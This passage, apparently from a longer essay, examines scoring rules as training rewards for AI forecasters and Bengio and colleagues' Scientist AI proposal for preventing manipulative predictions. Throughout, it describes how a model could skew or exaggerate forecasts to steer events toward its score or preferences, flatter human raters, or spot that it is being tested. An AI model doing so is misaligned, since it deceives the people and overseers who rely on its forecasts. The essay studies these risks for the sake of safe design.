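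A model with no preferences about outcomes, which Bengio and colleagues call disinterested, would have no reason to lie. The results about stakes don't apply to it, but two other problems remain. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, something still has to choose between them. The model may also be wrong about options that nobody tries, because it has no data on them.

### Proper scores as rewards

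Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more common. For questions with checkable answers, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward is not a proper score and should make models overconfident. The average reward equals the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so the model can expect a higher reward if it exaggerates, as the weather example in the first section showed.

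*Narrow Decision Models* also describes a reward that avoids this. The model gets 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave to the answer it chose. Suppose the right answer is A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, choosing A earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and choosing B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training therefore shifts probability from A to B until they reach 0.7 and 0.3. On average, the adjustments point in the same direction as those from the quadratic score, but the developer only has to find out whether the chosen answer was right.

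A more direct method is to ask the model for a probability and use a proper score as the reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies the quadratic score with k = 1 to a model with 14 billion weights. When the model fails to give a readable number, one version assigns a score of −1 and another assigns −0.25. The milder penalty is enough to discourage evasion, because a report of 0.5 always scores −0.25 and an honest forecaster's expected score is never lower than that.

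Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper scores as rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained copies of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested them on 965 others. In the table, the squared error is the average of (r − y)². The calibration error is the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

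| Reward | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Weighted towards 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

A forecaster who maximised its expected score would give the same reports under all five rewards. The trained models differed, probably because training stops well short of the best possible report and each score corrects errors most strongly where its curve G bends most sharply. This may be why the score that bends mainly near 0.5 helped least, since only 28.5% of the test events happened. But the main comparison used only one training run per reward, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

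A training method can also undo the effect of a proper score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, but *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation can change which probability the model learns to report.

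The quadratic score shows why. With k = 1, an event that happens pushes the report r up at a rate of 2(1 − r), and one that doesn't happen pushes it down at a rate of 2r. If the event has probability p, the pushes balance on average when

p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r,

which means that r = p. But in a group of similar reports, the standard deviation of the rewards is also proportional to 1 − r if the event happens and to r if it doesn't. Dividing by it makes the two pushes equally strong, so the more frequent one wins. If the event has a 0.7 chance, the model drifts towards reporting 1.

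With more than two outcomes, the division can make forecasts too confident or too cautious. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred, so a developer who checked only whether the model's top answer was right would have missed the problem. Both Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues left out the division.

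Ye and colleagues also trained their model, GLM-4.5-Air, to look for evidence. It searched an archive of news articles, forecast the same event on several dates and received a score for each forecast. On a test of 230 events, many with more than two possible outcomes, the squared error summed over outcomes fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome an equal chance would have produced an error of 0.771.

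Even a well-designed reward can't correct for errors in the answers. A proper score elicits the probability of the recorded outcome, which may not be the true one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automatic method of settling questions. If the records are wrong 5% of the time in either direction, the best report for an event with a 0.01 chance is

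0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059.

A model can also sometimes infer the answer to an old question from the fact that the answer is already known. Suppose a developer in 2025 asks a model, as though it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the developer can only know the answer in 2025 if it is no. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work this out, so rewarding it for the right answer does not teach it to forecast.

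### Whether a forecast's effects can reach training

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on questions whose answers were already settled, and the system that recorded the outcomes never saw the forecasts. The model therefore couldn't raise its score by changing what happened. Other training methods allow a forecast's effects to influence its score.

In the earlier petrol example with s = 0.5, a report of 0.6 leads to a 0.6 chance of a shortage, and a report of 1 leads to a 0.8 chance. Suppose shortages occurred in 60% of comparable weeks before anyone published forecasts.

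| Method | Report it favours |
|---|---|
| Fit past outcomes | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | 0.6 |
| Refit repeatedly to new outcomes, treating them as fixed | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of published forecasts | 1 |
| Keep the version with the best score after release | 1 |
| Reward answers that a human rater approves of | The rater's own estimate |

Reinforcement learning on published forecasts favours reporting 1 because each forecast is scored on the week that follows it, and the exaggerated report makes that week more predictable.

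Selecting a model by its scores after release has the same effect, even if it was trained only on historical data. Suppose a developer has two saved versions of a model (checkpoints), one that always reports 0.6 and one that always reports 1. She tries each for 100 weeks in separate but similar regions and keeps the one with the better average score. About five times in six, she will choose the one that exaggerates. If she compared them on past weeks instead, their expected scores would be −0.24 and −0.40, and she would almost certainly choose the accurate one. Ye and colleagues selected their checkpoints this safer way, using resolved events they had kept out of training.

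But choosing the model that scores best on past questions creates the same incentives as a forecasting contest. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. A model that reports 0.5 on every question scores −0.25. A model that assumes a particular side will win scores 0 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Its expected score is lower, at −0.5, but it has a 50% chance of beating every honest model. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a different starting date, so that no single event decides the ranking.

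Human approval distorts forecasts in a different way. If a rater believes q and rewards the model by −(r − q)², training favours q whatever the true probability is. If the reward combines this with a quadratic score in proportions w and 1 − w, training favours

(1 − w)p + wq.

If the proportions are equal, p = 0.6 and the rater believes 0.2, the model learns to report 0.4, provided it can guess the rater's view. Bengio and colleagues argue that training on human feedback rewards answers for their effects on the people who judge them, and cite flattery of users as a familiar result. If the rater waits for the outcome before judging, a forecast that led to a pleasing result may earn approval even if it was wrong.

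### How manipulation could still arise

A developer who uses only historical data prevents a forecast's effects from directly influencing training, but she may still end up with a manipulative model. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways this could happen:

- the model may compare possible reports by their expected scores, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to;
- other kinds of selection may favour manipulation, such as competition between companies, or population-based training, which runs many versions of a model side by side and copies the most successful;
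- a model trained on historical data may generalise in an unintended way when it knows that it can influence events;
- developers may create powerful models by a method that does not adjust weights step by step in this way.

Some of these concerns are several years old. *Joint Scoring Rules* credits Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) with the example of population-based training, and Hubinger and colleagues (2023) with the warning that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

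Historical data can't distinguish an honest model from one that maximizes its score, because the two give the same answers when forecasts don't affect the outcome. For example, both report 0.6 for past petrol shortages. After release, the honest model still reports 0.6, while the other reports 1 if it can predict how drivers react. More historical data would not help, so safety depends on which kind of model training tends to produce.

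### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues argue that training can be made unlikely to produce a dangerous model. Their design, called the Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a broad set of initial beliefs, called the prior, on a fixed dataset. This posterior can be wrong, but it involves no goals that would lead to misreporting. They call a Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior.

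Before training, an automatic process labels every record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a statement someone made. If a drug company announces that its drug will work, the dataset records only that the company made the announcement. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug will work. This is meant to make the Predictor explain people's claims and goals without imitating them. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labeling process must achieve but don't provide a method for it.

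Their main requirement is that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that the training objective, weight updates and choice of checkpoints may not reward or penalise a Predictor for the effects of its released answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on the outcomes of published forecasts, selection by performance after release, and rewards for effects that are only predicted. Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, and may add what happened after release to a later Predictor's dataset as ordinary observations.

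A formal version of the requirement is a symmetry condition. If the prior treats two futures as interchangeable, swapping them must not change how training treats a Predictor. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and the chance of a step right equals the released forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range makes itself accurate, so a Predictor could steer the marker without losing accuracy.

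Left and right are mirror images in this example. If a Predictor treats them alike and leans right at position 3, it must lean left by the same amount at position −3. It therefore can't guide the marker to position 5 from every starting point, but it could still guide it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They apply the requirement to the training process because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

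The Predictor estimates what would happen if a given forecast were released, treating the release as imposed from outside. For the bank, it estimates, for example, how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed 0.1, which is f(0.1). A separate program, the Scaffold, decides which forecast to publish by looking for a figure that would be accurate once released. If there are several, it chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the least harmful. Under that rule, it would print 0.1 rather than 0.6 or 0.9. If no figure would be accurate, as in the social distancing example, it can release the one that comes closest.

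The Scaffold also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more. For example, raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7. The rule compares releasing the answer with giving none, so it assumes that giving none is the safe choice.

This makes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts explicit, but the Scaffold still relies on the Predictor's estimates for figures that the newspaper never prints. If the Predictor wrongly estimated that printing 0.1 would create a 0.2 chance of a run, the Scaffold would reject 0.1 and nobody would discover the error. The forecaster who understated the heart drug's chances went undetected in the same way. The design therefore depends on training not producing a Predictor that makes such errors in a coordinated, harmful pattern.

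### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, with the check for harm in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a set limit. They prove that at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose we group Predictors before training, when their weights are random, by their training loss, so that those in each group are about equally far from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R at any step, so the average over all the groups can't be higher.

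Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and it would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for them all to be severely harmed. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

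But the size of R depends heavily on how the errors are related. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the dangerous share would be 1%. A learned goal could be such a flaw, because it could affect every relevant answer at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors would still have to form a rare pattern, whatever caused them, but acknowledge that the pattern might not be rare if it matched the directions in which Predictors with the same loss vary most.

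The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. That could happen if some feature that improves accuracy tends to come with a harmful goal. The theorem assumes that C has a finite limit but does not show that C is small. If C were as large as 1/R, the bound would be 1 and rule nothing out.

Nobody can compute either number directly. Random weights almost never produce an accurate Predictor, so sampling random networks reveals little about the groups of accurate Predictors, which matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

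They also give a simpler result that doesn't involve C. If training brings the Predictor close enough to its target, the deployed system becomes as safe as one that used the target itself. The result doesn't cover the intermediate Predictors that training produces. It also assumes that the target would be safe in use, which could be false because many answers that each raise the risk slightly could together raise it a lot.

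### Objections to the design

A capable system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards this. Their reply answers the problem of feedback from published forecasts well, and it also excludes population-based training that ranks models by their results after release. It answers the problem of generalisation less well, because a model that searches for the highest-scoring report can fit the historical data as well as an honest one. Bengio and colleagues have to rely on the bound to show that such models are rare.

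They also suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts do affect events and adding the results to the dataset. This would help the Predictor learn how people react to forecasts, though a model could also use that knowledge to steer people.

Another objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally, a problem alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. In the Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer proposes explicit statements that might account for an answer, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. A false explanation should tend to conflict with the Predictor's other estimates and so raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a model might represent things it can't express in words.

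Critics might also expect a system that only predicts to lose out to rivals that run experiments and use tools. The proposed answer is to put these abilities in the Scaffold, where people can inspect the goals. But the safety argument does not cover agents built around the Predictor. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, malicious queries, honest mistakes caused by too little data, and several Predictors influencing one another. Influence between Predictors matters for public forecasts because competing newspapers might each publish their own.

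The case for the design is theoretical so far. Bengio and colleagues say it should not start from an existing language model, but suggest that fine-tuning one with their methods could provide early evidence about its safety and accuracy.

### How current AI forecasters behave

The combined forecasts of several language models rival those of groups of people, according to research cited in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). Paleka and colleagues warn that such comparisons can overstate the models' ability, because many test questions come from prediction platforms and a model may copy the human forecasts from its training data or search results. They recommend measuring how far a model improves on the human forecasts. If a model does forecast as well as people, a principal who suspects it of dishonesty may have no better forecaster to consult.

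The theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecaster has a definite belief p, but language models often give probabilities that contradict one another. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's returns on various stocks, putting each question in a separate conversation. One model gave a 0.4000 chance that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two combined, although the first two probabilities add up to 0.7833. Someone who could bet at these odds would make a guaranteed profit by buying a bet on each of the two ranges and selling a bet on the combined range.

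Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. The models' average squared errors differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. A model can therefore have a respectable accuracy record even though its forecasts are inconsistent with one another. Adding a relevant news headline made the forecasts less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold.

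Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance of success in everyday and business situations, and separately for the chance of failure. For 14 models, the two estimates added up to between 104% and 117% on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they added up to 95% and 92% on average. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100% as optimism and a sum below 100% as pessimism.

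But the sum doesn't show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic. A model that gives success 70% and failure 50% has the same sum as one that gives the reverse. The result is therefore better evidence of incoherence than of optimism. Cho and Koshiyama also compared the probabilities that models gave for the same situations before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The sum rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models.

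Some evidence also suggests that models have preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve were risk-averse to some degree, but the strength of a preference could change when the researchers reordered the options or added a clearly worse one. Fine-tuning could also give an open model a chosen attitude to risk.

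A model that is cautious with an imaginary portfolio may not be cautious about its own score, and its caution does not show that it would skew a forecast to get an outcome it preferred. None of these three studies let a forecast decide anything that the model appeared to care about. The advisers that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested did exaggerate, but the experimenters had told them what to want.

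A more direct test would fine-tune a model to prefer one decision, then ask it for the same forecasts both when that decision depends on them and when it doesn't. If the model behaved like the mayor's weather forecaster, its reports would change mainly when its original forecast was just short of the threshold for its preferred decision. The test would need many questions and carefully matched prompts, because current models' forecasts also change when no decision depends on them.
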